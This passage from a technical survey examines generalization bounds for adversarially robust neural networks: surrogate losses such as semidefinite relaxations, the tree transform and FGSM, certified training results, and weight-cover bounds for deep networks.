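They prove a bound on $t$ in one special case, with an $\ell_2$ attack, orthogonal weight vectors of length at least $w_{\min}$ and all output weights equal to 1. For $p=2$ it reads

$$t\le\frac{4\tau^2B^2}{\varepsilon^2w_{\min}^2},$$

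where $\tau$ is a cap on the Frobenius norm of the matrix of weight vectors. The proof asserts that $Z$ is empty whenever the weights are orthogonal, but the example with input $(0.1,10)$ contradicts this. The bound is also empty of content. With $t$ orthogonal vectors of length at least $w_{\min}$, the Frobenius norm is at least $w_{\min}\sqrt t$, so the right-hand side is at least $4tB^2/\varepsilon^2$. Since $B\ge\varepsilon$, the inequality holds for every $t$.

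No limit of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ holds for this class in general. Let the weights be the first $t$ coordinate vectors, for any $t\le d$. For each nonempty subset $P$ of them, take a training input with label $+1$ whose coordinates equal $c/\sqrt{|P|}$ on $P$, for some $c$ slightly above $\varepsilon$, and are slightly negative on the other $t-|P|$. The attacker's best move lowers each coordinate in $P$ by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{|P|}$, which leaves exactly the neurons in $P$ active. An input with all $t$ coordinates negative gives the empty subset. These $2^t$ inputs shatter all $t$ neurons, and their lengths need only be slightly greater than $\varepsilon$. With 16 neurons in 16 dimensions, each of 65,536 examples can therefore have a different pattern. Then $\Pi^*=n$, and the bound no longer shrinks as intended.

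Real data might produce far fewer patterns than this construction, and a bound on the number for a particular distribution would still be useful. No later work appears to have developed ε-adversarial shattering to get one. Later proofs have gone back to using covers. *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) uses a cover to bound the complexity of disagreements between pairs of two-layer ReLU networks, which governs how well robustness carries over from one data distribution to another.

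Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, use a cover to bound the complexity of shallow ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their random initial values during training. Near those values, the network is approximately linear in its weights. The bound grows in proportion to the distance from initialization and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. It includes a perturbation term that depends on the width and grows at most like the fourth root of the largest perturbation's Euclidean length.

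With this bound, Li and Telgarsky prove that adversarial training with early stopping can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible robust risk, provided training uses the exact worst-case perturbations. Early stopping keeps the weights near their initial values. The theorem therefore applies to an early phase of training, before the robust overfitting that produces the largest generalization gaps in practice.

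## Surrogate losses that replace the attacker's maximization

A surrogate loss replaces the robust loss with one that does not require searching for the worst-case input, so the standard proofs can apply. Khim and Loh, and separately Yin and colleagues, used surrogates that are never below the robust loss to bound the robust test error, but not the robust generalization gap. A later surrogate, the loss on an input produced by a one-step attack, can fall below the robust loss and bounds neither the robust test error nor the gap.

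### What a surrogate can bound

Let $\hat\ell$ be a surrogate with values in $[0,C]$, let $\hat R$ and $\hat R_n$ be its population and training averages, and let $\hat{\mathcal H}$ be the class of surrogate losses. If $\hat\ell\ge\tilde\ell$ for every network and every example, the usual theorem applied to $\hat\ell$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\tilde R(f)\le\hat R(f)\le\hat R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\hat{\mathcal H})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

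A small surrogate training loss and a small complexity therefore guarantee a small robust test loss. Subtracting the robust training loss from both ends gives

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\le\big[\hat R_n(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\big]+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\hat{\mathcal H})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term in brackets is the average slack of the surrogate on the training set, and more data does not remove it. As an extreme case, a surrogate that always equals $C$ is never below the robust loss, and its complexity is zero because its losses are the same for every network. But the robust gap can still be anything up to $C$.

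If the surrogate can fall below the robust loss, the first inequality in the chain fails. For example, a surrogate that always equals 0 has zero training loss and zero complexity, however large the robust test loss is. The loss under any particular attack is never above the robust loss, so a high value proves that the network is vulnerable, but a low value doesn't prove that it is robust.

### The semidefinite relaxation

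Yin and colleagues took their surrogate from Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, who designed it for ReLU networks with one hidden layer under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Researchers still test verification methods on networks trained with it. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), for example, includes one such network with 500 hidden units.

Let $u_k$ be the output weights for class $k$, and let $v=u_k-u_y$ for some wrong class $k$. The attacker wants to raise the score difference

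$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^hv_j\,(\langle w_j,x\rangle)_+.$$

Moving each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ raises $g$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient along the way. Each hidden neuron contributes $v_jw_j$ to the gradient if it is active and nothing if it is not. The relaxation lets every neuron's activity $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, even if no input near $x$ produces that combination. Writing the $\ell_1$ norm as a maximum over $t_i$ between $-1$ and 1 gives

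$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}g(x')\le g(x)+\varepsilon\max_{s,t}\sum_{j,i}v_jW_{ji}\,s_jt_i,$$

where $W_{ji}$ is the $i$-th entry of $w_j$.

This maximum is still hard to compute, because it contains products of unknowns. Substituting $s_j=(1+r_j)/2$, with $r_j$ between $-1$ and 1, turns the sum into $\frac14z^\top Qz$, where $z=(1,t,r)$ and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix built from $v$ and the first-layer matrix $W_1$. The matrix $zz^\top$ is positive semidefinite and has diagonal entries of at most 1. Allowing any matrix $P$ with these two properties can only raise the maximum, and it leaves a convex problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time:

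$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}g(x')\le g(x)+\frac\varepsilon4\max_{P\succeq0,\;P_{ii}\le1}\langle Q(v,W_1),P\rangle.$$

In $Q$, the constant 1 must pair with the pixel variables $t_i$. Yin and colleagues print a matrix that pairs it with the neuron variables $r_j$ instead, which makes the inequality false. For a single neuron $(x_1-x_2)_+$ with $v=1$, their version would limit the increase to $\varepsilon$, but an attacker who raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ can gain $2\varepsilon$. The mistake doesn't affect their margin bound, because the entries of both matrices satisfy the same size limit.

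To cover all pairs of classes, Yin and colleagues subtract one penalty from the ordinary margin,

$$\Delta=\frac\varepsilon2\max_k\max_{P\succeq0,\;P_{ii}\le1}\langle Q(u_k,W_1),P\rangle,$$

and apply the ramp loss to the result. The penalty depends on the weights but not on the example.

Suppose that $s_1$ and $s_2$ cap the spectral norms of the two layers, $b_1$ caps the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights, and $b_2$ caps the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the vectors $u_k$. Let $d_{\max}$ be the largest of $d$, $h$ and $K$, and let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs. The robust test error is then at most the fraction of training examples whose ordinary margin is at most $\gamma+\Delta$, plus the usual confidence term, plus

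$$\frac1\gamma\left(\frac4{n^{3/2}}+\frac{60\log n\,\log(2d_{\max})}{n}\,\|X\|_F\,s_1s_2\left[\Big(\frac{b_1}{s_1}\Big)^{2/3}+\Big(\frac{b_2}{s_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right]^{3/2}+\frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The middle term is the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky for an unattacked network, and the last term comes from the penalty. Every entry of $P$ has absolute value at most 1, so $\langle Q(u_k,W_1),P\rangle$ is at most four times $\sum_j|u_{kj}|\,\|w_j\|_1$, and $\Delta\le2\varepsilon b_1b_2$. The penalty is the same for every example, so the attack adds one random sum times one norm, as it does for linear classifiers.

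The $\ell_1$ cap $b_1$ keeps the input dimension out of the attack term. Yin and colleagues conclude that limiting the $\ell_1$ norm of the first layer may improve robust generalization. If the cap is instead on the Frobenius norm, $\|W_1\|_F\le M_1$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\sum_j|u_{kj}|\,\|w_j\|_1\le\sqrt d\,M_1\|u_k\|_2$, so $\sqrt d\,M_1$ replaces $b_1$ in the attack term. The same factor $\sqrt d$ appears for an $\ell_2$-bounded linear classifier, and the same caution about the length of images applies.

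On MNIST, the bound is uninformative for every network, for reasons unrelated to the attack. With the caps set to a network's own norms, $b_1\ge s_1$ and $b_2\ge s_2$, so the middle term is at least about $525\,s_1s_2/\gamma$ for 60,000 images. No image has Euclidean norm above 28, so no margin can exceed about $40\,s_1s_2$. A larger $\gamma$ would count every training example as a margin error, and any smaller $\gamma$ makes the middle term greater than 13.

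### The tree transform

Khim and Loh allow the attacker to choose a different perturbation for every path through the network. For a network with one output and one hidden layer, each path goes through one neuron. The attacker who wants to lower $yf(x')$ lowers the neurons for which $yu_j$ is positive and raises the others. By the formula for linear classifiers, an $\ell_r$ attack can move the value of neuron $j$ before activation by at most $\varepsilon\|w_j\|_{r^*}$. This gives the transformed network

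$$Tf(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^hu_j\,\rho\big(\langle w_j,x\rangle-y\,\mathrm{sgn}(u_j)\,\varepsilon\|w_j\|_{r^*}\big).$$

The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the separate minima, so $y\,Tf(x,y)\le\min_{x'}yf(x')$. The loss of $Tf$ is therefore at least the robust loss of $f$ for any loss function that never increases with the margin.

Deeper networks need the same step at each layer. The minimum first moves inside the sum over the last hidden layer. Because each activation function is increasing, the minimum then passes through it to the weighted sum below, with minimum and maximum swapping wherever the connecting weight is negative. Repeating this down to the first layer leaves a separate perturbed input for each path. Two hidden layers of two neurons each give four such inputs, and drawing a separate branch for each path turns the network into a tree.

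The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the cost. Let

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)_++\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)_+,$$

with input $(1,0)$, label $+1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.25. Each neuron on its own can be lowered to 0.5, so the tree transform gives a margin of 0.5. No single input lowers both neurons that far, and the true worst-case margin is 0.75.

Three hidden layers of 100 neurons would give a million paths, but computing $Tf$ doesn't require building the tree. Each first-layer neuron takes only two values in the tree, its lowest and its highest, so one can compute $Tf$ by carrying a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. This is the same calculation as interval bound propagation (IBP), now the most common relaxation in certified training, which trains networks so that a program can prove their predictions robust. Measurements of how loose IBP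 is therefore also apply to the tree transform.

The transform contains no minimization, so the layer-by-layer proof of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir works again. Let $a_j$ cap the $\ell_1$ norm of each row of $W_j$ for $j\ge2$. In the first layer, let $M_1$ cap the Frobenius norm and $m_1$ the $\ell_{r^*}$ norm of each row. For inputs of Euclidean length at most $B$, Khim and Loh prove

$$\mathfrak R_S(T\mathcal F)\le(M_1B+\varepsilon m_1)\left(\prod_{j=2}^La_j\right)\frac{\sqrt{2(L-1)\log2}+1}{\sqrt n}.$$

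For a 1-Lipschitz loss with values in $[0,1]$, the robust risk is at most the training loss of $Tf$ plus twice this complexity plus the confidence term. The robust risk is also at most the risk of $Tf$, and the two-neuron example shows that the two can differ, although the paper's corollary states that they are equal. With $K$ classes, each score has its own tree, and the factor multiplying the complexity rises from 2 to $8K/\gamma$.

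The attack barely changes the complexity. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $m_1\le\sqrt d\,M_1$, so the bound grows by at most a fraction $\varepsilon\sqrt d/B$, which is again about 6% with the CIFAR-10 values used for linear classifiers. The training term is now the harder one to keep small, because the transform can lower a margin by up to $\varepsilon m_1\prod_{j\ge2}a_j$ even if no real attack could. For the cross-entropy loss, Khim and Loh show that the transform increases the training loss by at most this product times the average slope of the loss at $Tf$. The slope is small on examples that $Tf$ classifies correctly by a wide margin, so the bound is useful for networks that do well even under the relaxation.

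### The loss at a one-step attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

The FGSM input $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ is the worst-case input if the network is linear over the whole perturbation set. *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks* (Gao and Wang, 2021) bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses $\ell(f(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),y)$ for deep networks.

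Their bound depends on the spectral norms and ranks of the weight matrices, and it doesn't grow with depth. Gao's dissertation, *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, explains why. A layer of rank $k$ passes on only $k$ independent numbers, and if the spectral norms are capped, all later layers together form one Lipschitz function of those numbers. Adding layers under the same caps keeps the network within this class. The rank must be small for this to help, because the complexity of the class of all Lipschitz functions of $k$ variables shrinks only like $n^{-1/k}$ when $k>2$. For $k=10$, halving the complexity requires about a thousand times as much data.

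The proof also assumes that the gradient of the loss has norm at least some $\kappa>0$ throughout the domain. Complexity proofs require similar networks to have similar losses, so a small change in the weights must not move the attacked input far. The Euclidean version of the attack moves the input by $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient. When $g$ is near zero, an arbitrarily small change in it can reverse the direction of the attack. If every gradient has Euclidean norm at least $\kappa$, changing $g$ by $\delta$ changes the unit vector $g/\|g\|_2$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\kappa$.

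Xiao and colleagues object that the assumption may fail in practice and that the bound, which has $\kappa$ in a denominator, grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero. Ordinary training pushes $\kappa$ towards zero. For example, the logistic loss has a slope of about 0.000045 at a margin of 10, so if the network's gradient has length 1, $1/\kappa$ is at least 22,000. Also, a class defined only by norm caps includes the network with all weights zero, whose gradient is zero everywhere.

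Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, make the same kind of assumption for the Euclidean one-step attack. They also require smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. Their bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which studies how a network behaves when its weights change slightly at random. The bound led them to limit the spectral norm of each layer, which raised the attacked test accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 by 9 percentage points for the one-step attack and 11 for its multi-step version. Neither accuracy is guaranteed to hold against other attacks.

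Even if all the assumptions hold, a bound on the FGSM loss controls only the FGSM test error. Consider the network $f(x)=(x_1)_+-6(x_2)_+$ at the input $(1,-0.1)$, with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. The second neuron is inactive, so the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero. FGSM therefore changes only $x_1$ and reduces the margin to 0.75. But also raising $x_2$ to 0.15 activates the second neuron and lowers the margin to $-0.15$, so the network misclassifies this attacked input even though its FGSM error is zero.

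The table below compares the surrogates on this network and on the earlier one. Both have a margin of 1 before the attack.

| Worst-case margin according to | $\frac12(x_1+x_2)_++\frac12(x_1-x_2)_+$ at $(1,0)$ | $(x_1)_+-6(x_2)_+$ at $(1,-0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimization | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.70 | −0.75 |
| Tree transform | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| FGSM | 0.75 | 0.75 |

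The relaxations never overstate the margin, but neither is always better. The tree transform is exact for the second network because its neurons use different pixels, so the same perturbation can be the worst case for both. The semidefinite relaxation is loose for this network because it treats the second neuron as active along the whole path, although it becomes active only once $x_2$ has risen by 0.1.

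The FGSM error is fairly common in practice. Networks trained only on FGSM examples can reach high accuracy against FGSM but almost none against PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

### Robust error and the robust gap

Xiao and colleagues group all three surrogates together and say that they "cannot bound the robust generalization gap". *Bridging the Gap*, also by Xiao and colleagues, adds that surrogates cannot bound the ARC either. Mustafa and colleagues cite a similar objection from Awasthi and colleagues, that an upper bound on the robust loss need not give a meaningful generalization bound for that loss.

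The claim about the gap is correct because the surrogate's complexity can be far below the ARC. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Yin and colleagues cite has a robust gap of about 49 points. If a relaxation could not certify any of that network's predictions, the surrogate error would be 100% on both the training and test sets, so the surrogate gap would be zero.

Although these surrogates share a category, the semidefinite relaxation and the tree transform still bound the robust test error, which is what a user of the classifier cares about, while the FGSM loss does not. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the tree transform bounds the robust population risk, but still object that its training term differs from the loss that adversarial training minimizes. That is true, though one can also train on the surrogate itself, as certified training does.

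An upper-bounding surrogate can also bound the robust generalization gap if one measures its slack, the amount by which the surrogate training error exceeds the robust training error. The robust training error is at least the training error under any attack, so the slack is at most the surrogate training error minus the attacked training error. Adding this difference to the complexity and confidence terms gives a valid bound on the gap. The bound is useful only if the surrogate is tight on the network being evaluated.

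### Looseness on trained networks

How tight a relaxation is depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares ordinary adversarial training with a certified method, AD-CERT, on the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. AD-CERT first trains a teacher network against PGD. It then trains a student to match, on attacked images, the teacher's predictions on the original images, while a second term in the student's loss penalizes the IBP bound.

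Each network is tested with both AutoAttack and a verifier. AutoAttack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. The verifier gives a lower limit by counting the images for which it can prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction.

| Data set | Attack radius | Teacher: AutoAttack | Teacher: certified | Student: AutoAttack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.97% | about 0% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
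| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.83% | about 0% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 72.41% | about 0% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.99% | about 0% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 33.16% | about 0% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For the students, the two limits differ by between 0.02 and 3.31 percentage points. For the teachers, they are so far apart that the certificate is uninformative. The teachers' certified accuracies of zero are based on only ten images per network, but the verifier failed to certify any of the fifty within 1,000 seconds each. The teachers' true robust accuracy may still be close to the AutoAttack figure, even though the verifier couldn't prove it.

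The verifier combines linear bounds with a search that splits the problem into smaller cases. Its bounds are much tighter than those from IBP alone, so the table understates how loose the tree transform is. If even this verifier certifies almost nothing for an adversarially trained network, IBP is unlikely to do better on the same network.

Making a network certifiable lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the teacher classifies 73.55% of unattacked images correctly and the student 53.69%. Certified accuracy at this radius has also improved slowly. Training on the IBP bound alone gives 35.28%, just over half a point below AD-CERT. SortNet, an architecture whose output can never change by more than the input does, reaches 40.39%. AD-CERT helps more at radius 2/255, where it reaches 65.08% certified accuracy, compared with 55.99% for IBP alone.

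In practice, a tighter relaxation usually makes a worse training loss. Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently gives poorer results than training with IBP, and they cite work that attributes this to the loss being less continuous and harder to optimize. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) likewise attributes IBP's popularity, despite its looseness, to how well its loss can be optimized. Training can adapt the network to the relaxation, so a loose method can end up fairly tight on the networks trained with it.

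The best recent methods give the IBP term only a small weight. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried weights from 0.0005 to 0.05. As they lowered the weight, accuracy on both original and attacked images rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The mixed training loss is not an upper bound on the robust loss, so a small value does not guarantee robustness. Applying the surrogate theorem therefore requires evaluating the full relaxation on the training set after training.

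A simpler way to certify a finished network's robust test error, without Rademacher complexity, is to run the verifier on images that played no part in choosing the network. With 10,000 such images, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the certified accuracy on the population is at most 1.5 percentage points below the measured figure. For the CIFAR-10 student at radius 8/255, this would give a lower bound of 34.3% on robust accuracy.

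## Deep networks and covers of the weights

Verifying a trained network bounds its robust test error but does not explain its robust generalization gap. For that, one needs a bound on the ARC itself. Xiao and colleagues posted one for networks of any depth in November 2022, which they describe as the first, and published a revised version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in June 2026. It covers fully connected networks

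$$f(x)=W_L\,\rho\big(W_{L-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x))\big),\qquad\|W_j\|_F\le M_j,$$

where the activation $\rho$ is 1-Lipschitz and $\rho(0)=0$. If no layer is wider than $h$ and the training inputs have norm at most $B$, the ARC is at most of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{L\log L}\,\prod_{j=1}^LM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir for networks without an attacker has the same product of norms and the same rate $1/\sqrt n$, but lacks the factor $h$. This factor makes the adversarial bound uninformative for networks of realistic size.

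### Comparing two robust losses at one input

To cover a class of robust losses, we need to show that networks with similar weights have similar robust losses. The worst-case inputs of two such networks can be far apart, but a short lemma avoids this problem by comparing both networks at the same input.

Fix an example $(x,y)$ with perturbation set $\mathcal B(x)$. Let $g_1(x')$ and $g_2(x')$ be the losses of two networks at the input $x'$ with label $y$, and let $\tilde g_1$ and $\tilde g_2$ be their maxima over $\mathcal B(x)$. The lemma states that some $\bar x$ in $\mathcal B(x)$ satisfies

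$$|\tilde g_1-\tilde g_2|\le|g_1(\bar x)-g_2(\bar x)|.$$

For the proof, number the networks so that $\tilde g_1\ge\tilde g_2$, and let $\bar x$ be a worst-case input for the first. Then $\tilde g_1=g_1(\bar x)$. The second robust loss is a maximum over the same set, so $\tilde g_2\ge g_2(\bar x)$. Subtracting gives

$$0\le\tilde g_1-\tilde g_2\le g_1(\bar x)-g_2(\bar x),$$

which completes the proof.

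The point $\bar x$, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example, is the worst-case input of whichever network has the larger robust loss. The proof requires only that the maximum exists and that the perturbation set is the same for both networks. It therefore needs no formula or algorithm for the optimal attack, and it also works for attacks such as rotations of an image. Awasthi and colleagues had already made this comparison in their proof for one hidden layer.

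Two linear functions of one variable show how the lemma helps. Let $f_1(x)=wx$ and $f_2(x)=-wx$ for a small positive $w$, and attack the input $x=1$, with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. The attacker wants a low output, so the worst-case input is 0.75 for $f_1$ and 1.25 for $f_2$. These inputs stay 0.5 apart as $w$ shrinks, even though the two functions become almost identical.

The worst-case outputs are $0.75w$ and $-1.25w$, which differ by $2w$. The function $f_2$ has the lower output and therefore the larger robust loss, so $\bar x=1.25$. At that input the ordinary outputs are $1.25w$ and $-1.25w$, so the lemma bounds the difference by $2.5w$.

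An earlier draft by Xiao, Fan and colleagues shows why a more obvious approach fails. Write $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ for the worst-case inputs of two linear functions with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ of size at most $M$. The triangle inequality gives

$$|w_1x_1^*-w_2x_2^*|\le|w_1-w_2|\,|x_1^*|+|w_2|\,|x_1^*-x_2^*|.$$

Without a formula for the attack, we know only that $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the last term could be as large as $2\varepsilon M$ no matter how close the weights are. The table below compares the two approaches for $M=1$.

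| Weights | Difference in worst-case outputs | Bound from the lemma | Bound from the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm0.1$ | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $\pm0.01$ | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| $\pm0.001$ | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.5025 |

A cover based on the triangle inequality could never have a radius below 0.5 here, and the resulting bound on the ARC would not shrink to zero with more data. The lemma instead gives

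$$|w_1x_1^*-w_2x_2^*|\le|w_1-w_2|(B+\varepsilon).$$

A grid of about $M(B+\varepsilon)/\zeta$ weights is therefore a $\zeta$-cover of the worst-case outputs. Without an attacker, the grid needs about $MB/\zeta$ weights.

### Changing one layer at a time

For a deep network, $\bar x$ depends on every weight of the two networks being compared, so we can't fix the first layer's outputs and then cover the second layer, as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky do. Xiao and colleagues instead bound the difference between the two networks at every input the attacker could reach.

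Let $f$ have weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and $f'$ have $W_1',\dots,W_L'$. Turn $f$ into $f'$ by replacing one matrix at a time, starting with the first. When we replace $W_j$, the layers below it already belong to $f'$, so layer $j$ receives the same vector $z$ before and after the replacement. A layer stretches a vector by at most its Frobenius norm, and the activation doesn't lengthen it, so

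$$\|z\|_2\le\|\bar x\|_2\prod_{k<j}M_k.$$

The replacement changes the output of layer $j$ by at most $\|W_j-W_j'\|_F\|z\|_2$. The layers above can amplify this change by at most $\prod_{k>j}M_k$. Adding up all $L$ replacements gives, for a network with one output,

$$|f(\bar x)-f'(\bar x)|\le\|\bar x\|_2\left(\prod_{k=1}^LM_k\right)\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\|W_j-W_j'\|_F}{M_j}.$$

Suppose for now that every attacked input has Euclidean length at most $B+\varepsilon$, and let $A=(B+\varepsilon)\prod_kM_k$. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, the lemma bounds the difference between the two robust losses by $A\sum_j\|W_j-W_j'\|_F/M_j$. This holds for every training example, even though $\bar x$ may differ between examples. If the weights in each layer $j$ of a ten-layer network change by 1% of $M_j$ in Frobenius norm, no robust loss changes by more than $0.1A$.

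An activation with Lipschitz constant $L_\rho$ multiplies the bound by $L_\rho^{L-1}$, because the signal passes through $L-1$ activations.

### From the weights to the ARC

Approximating each matrix $W_j$ to within $\delta_j=\zeta M_j/(LA)$ is enough to approximate every robust loss to within $\zeta$, because each layer then contributes at most $\zeta/L$ to the error.

If layer $j$ has $h_j$ units, with $h_0=d$, then $W_j$ has $h_jh_{j-1}$ entries. The set of matrices with $\|W_j\|_F\le M_j$ is a ball with that many dimensions, so it has a cover of at most

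$$\left(\frac{3M_j}{\delta_j}\right)^{h_jh_{j-1}}=\left(\frac{3LA}\zeta\right)^{h_jh_{j-1}}$$

matrices. Choosing one matrix from each layer's cover in every possible way gives a cover of the robust losses. Its size is the product of the sizes for the layers, so

$$\log N(\zeta)\le P\log\frac{3LA}\zeta,\qquad P=\sum_{j=1}^Lh_jh_{j-1},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in the network.

Dudley's integral converts this into a bound on the complexity. Contraction first removes the loss, leaving worst-case outputs of size at most $A$ with the same covering bound. Substituting $\zeta=At$ gives

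$$\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^A\sqrt{P\log\frac{3LA}\zeta}\,d\zeta=12A\sqrt{\frac Pn}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log(3L)+\log\frac1t}\,dt.$$

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so the last integral is at most $\sqrt{\log(3L)}+\sqrt\pi/2$. The second term is smaller than the first at any depth. Hence

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le24\,(B+\varepsilon)\left(\prod_{j=1}^LM_j\right)\sqrt{\frac{P\log(3L)}n}.$$

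A loss with Lipschitz constant $L_\phi$ multiplies the bound by $L_\phi$. If no layer has more than $h$ units, then $P\le Lh^2$, which gives the factor $h\sqrt{L\log L}$ in the simpler form of the bound.

### The attack norm and the input dimension

The theorem measures both $B$ and $\varepsilon$ in the attacker's norm $\ell_r$, but the proof uses a bound on the Euclidean length of the attacked input. For $r\le2$, the Euclidean length is at most the $\ell_r$ norm, so $B+\varepsilon$ bounds it. For $r>2$, the bound is $d^{1/2-1/r}(B+\varepsilon)$, which is $\sqrt d\,(B+\varepsilon)$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

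For $r=\infty$, $B$ is the largest pixel value, so most of this $\sqrt d$ comes from the length of the image rather than the attack. With 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the factor $\sqrt d(B+\varepsilon)$ is 57.2.

*Bridging the Gap*, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps the two parts separate, using the Euclidean length of the original input plus $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For images whose root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, this gives $27.7+1.7=29.4$. The attack contributes about 6% of the total, as it did in the bound for linear classifiers.

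A second version of the theorem bounds the $\ell_1$ norm of each row of $W_j$ by $M_j$. The largest entry of $W_jz$ in absolute value is then at most $M_j$ times that of $z$, so the proof can bound the largest entry at each layer instead of the Euclidean length. This version has the same constant, 24, and no factor of $\sqrt d$ under any $\ell_r$ attack.

As with linear classifiers, though, the $M_j$ in the two versions are different quantities. Suppose that all the weights in layer $j$ have size $a_j$. Each row then has $\ell_1$ norm $a_jh_{j-1}$, while the whole matrix has Frobenius norm $a_j\sqrt{h_jh_{j-1}}$. The ratio of the first to the second is $\sqrt{h_{j-1}/h_j}$. The product of these ratios over all the layers simplifies to $\sqrt{h_0/h_L}$, which is $\sqrt d$ for a network with one output. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the two bounds are therefore equal for such a network.

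The row version is better for sparse matrices. If each row has a single nonzero weight of size $a_j$, the $\ell_1$ norm of each row is $a_j$, while the Frobenius norm of the matrix is $a_j\sqrt{h_j}$. This makes the cap smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{h_j}$ in each hidden layer, in addition to the reduction by $\sqrt d$ at the input.

### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the network has $K$ outputs, and the loss is the ramp loss of the margin. If no score changes by more than $t$, the margin changes by at most $2t$ and the ramp loss by at most $2t/\gamma$. The lemma applies directly to this loss, so the proof doesn't need to know which wrong class the attacker aims for. Xiao and colleagues obtain

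$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac{48}\gamma\,\max\big(1,d^{\frac12-\frac1r}\big)(B+\varepsilon)\left(\prod_{j=1}^LM_j\right)\sqrt{\frac{P\log(3L)}n}.$$

Measuring the change in the scores by its Euclidean length would give $\sqrt2$ in place of 2 and lower the 48 to 34.

An earlier draft by Xiao and colleagues claimed that this bound is independent of $K$, and concluded that the number of classes doesn't affect robust generalization in terms of the ARC. The published version drops the claim. $K$ doesn't appear explicitly in the formula, but it affects both $P$ and $M_L$ because the last matrix has $K$ rows.

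In a ten-layer network with 512 inputs and 512 units in each hidden layer, going from 10 to 1,000 classes adds about half a million weights to the original 2.4 million, which raises the bound by 10%. The increase in $M_L$ has a much larger effect, because the Frobenius norm of the last layer grows as $\sqrt K$ if the weight vector for each class keeps its length. This raises the bound by another factor of 10.

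The dependence on $K$ is stronger for a linear classifier, which has only one layer. Here $P=Kd$, and if each class's weight vector has norm at most $M$, the Frobenius norm can reach $M\sqrt K$. The bound then grows as $K\sqrt d$, whereas Yin and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers grows as $K\sqrt K$. Covering the weights therefore gives a better bound only when there are more classes than input dimensions.

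### A bound that counts parameters

The bound depends on the width through the number of weights, as it did with one hidden layer. The logarithm of the size of each layer's cover is proportional to the number of weights in that layer, however tight the norm caps are, and Dudley's integral takes the square root of the sum of these logarithms over the layers.

For $L=10$, $h=512$ and $n=50{,}000$, the factor $h\sqrt{L\log L}/\sqrt n$ is about 11. The complexity can't exceed $A$, so a bound of $11A$ is uninformative whatever the norms are.

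The factor of 11 also leaves out the constant. With 512 inputs and one output, the network has about 2.36 million weights, and the full bound is $304A$. The bound falls below $A$ only with more than 4.6 billion examples, or about 2,000 per weight. For the same network and original sample size, the bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir without an attacker is $0.021B\prod_jM_j$.

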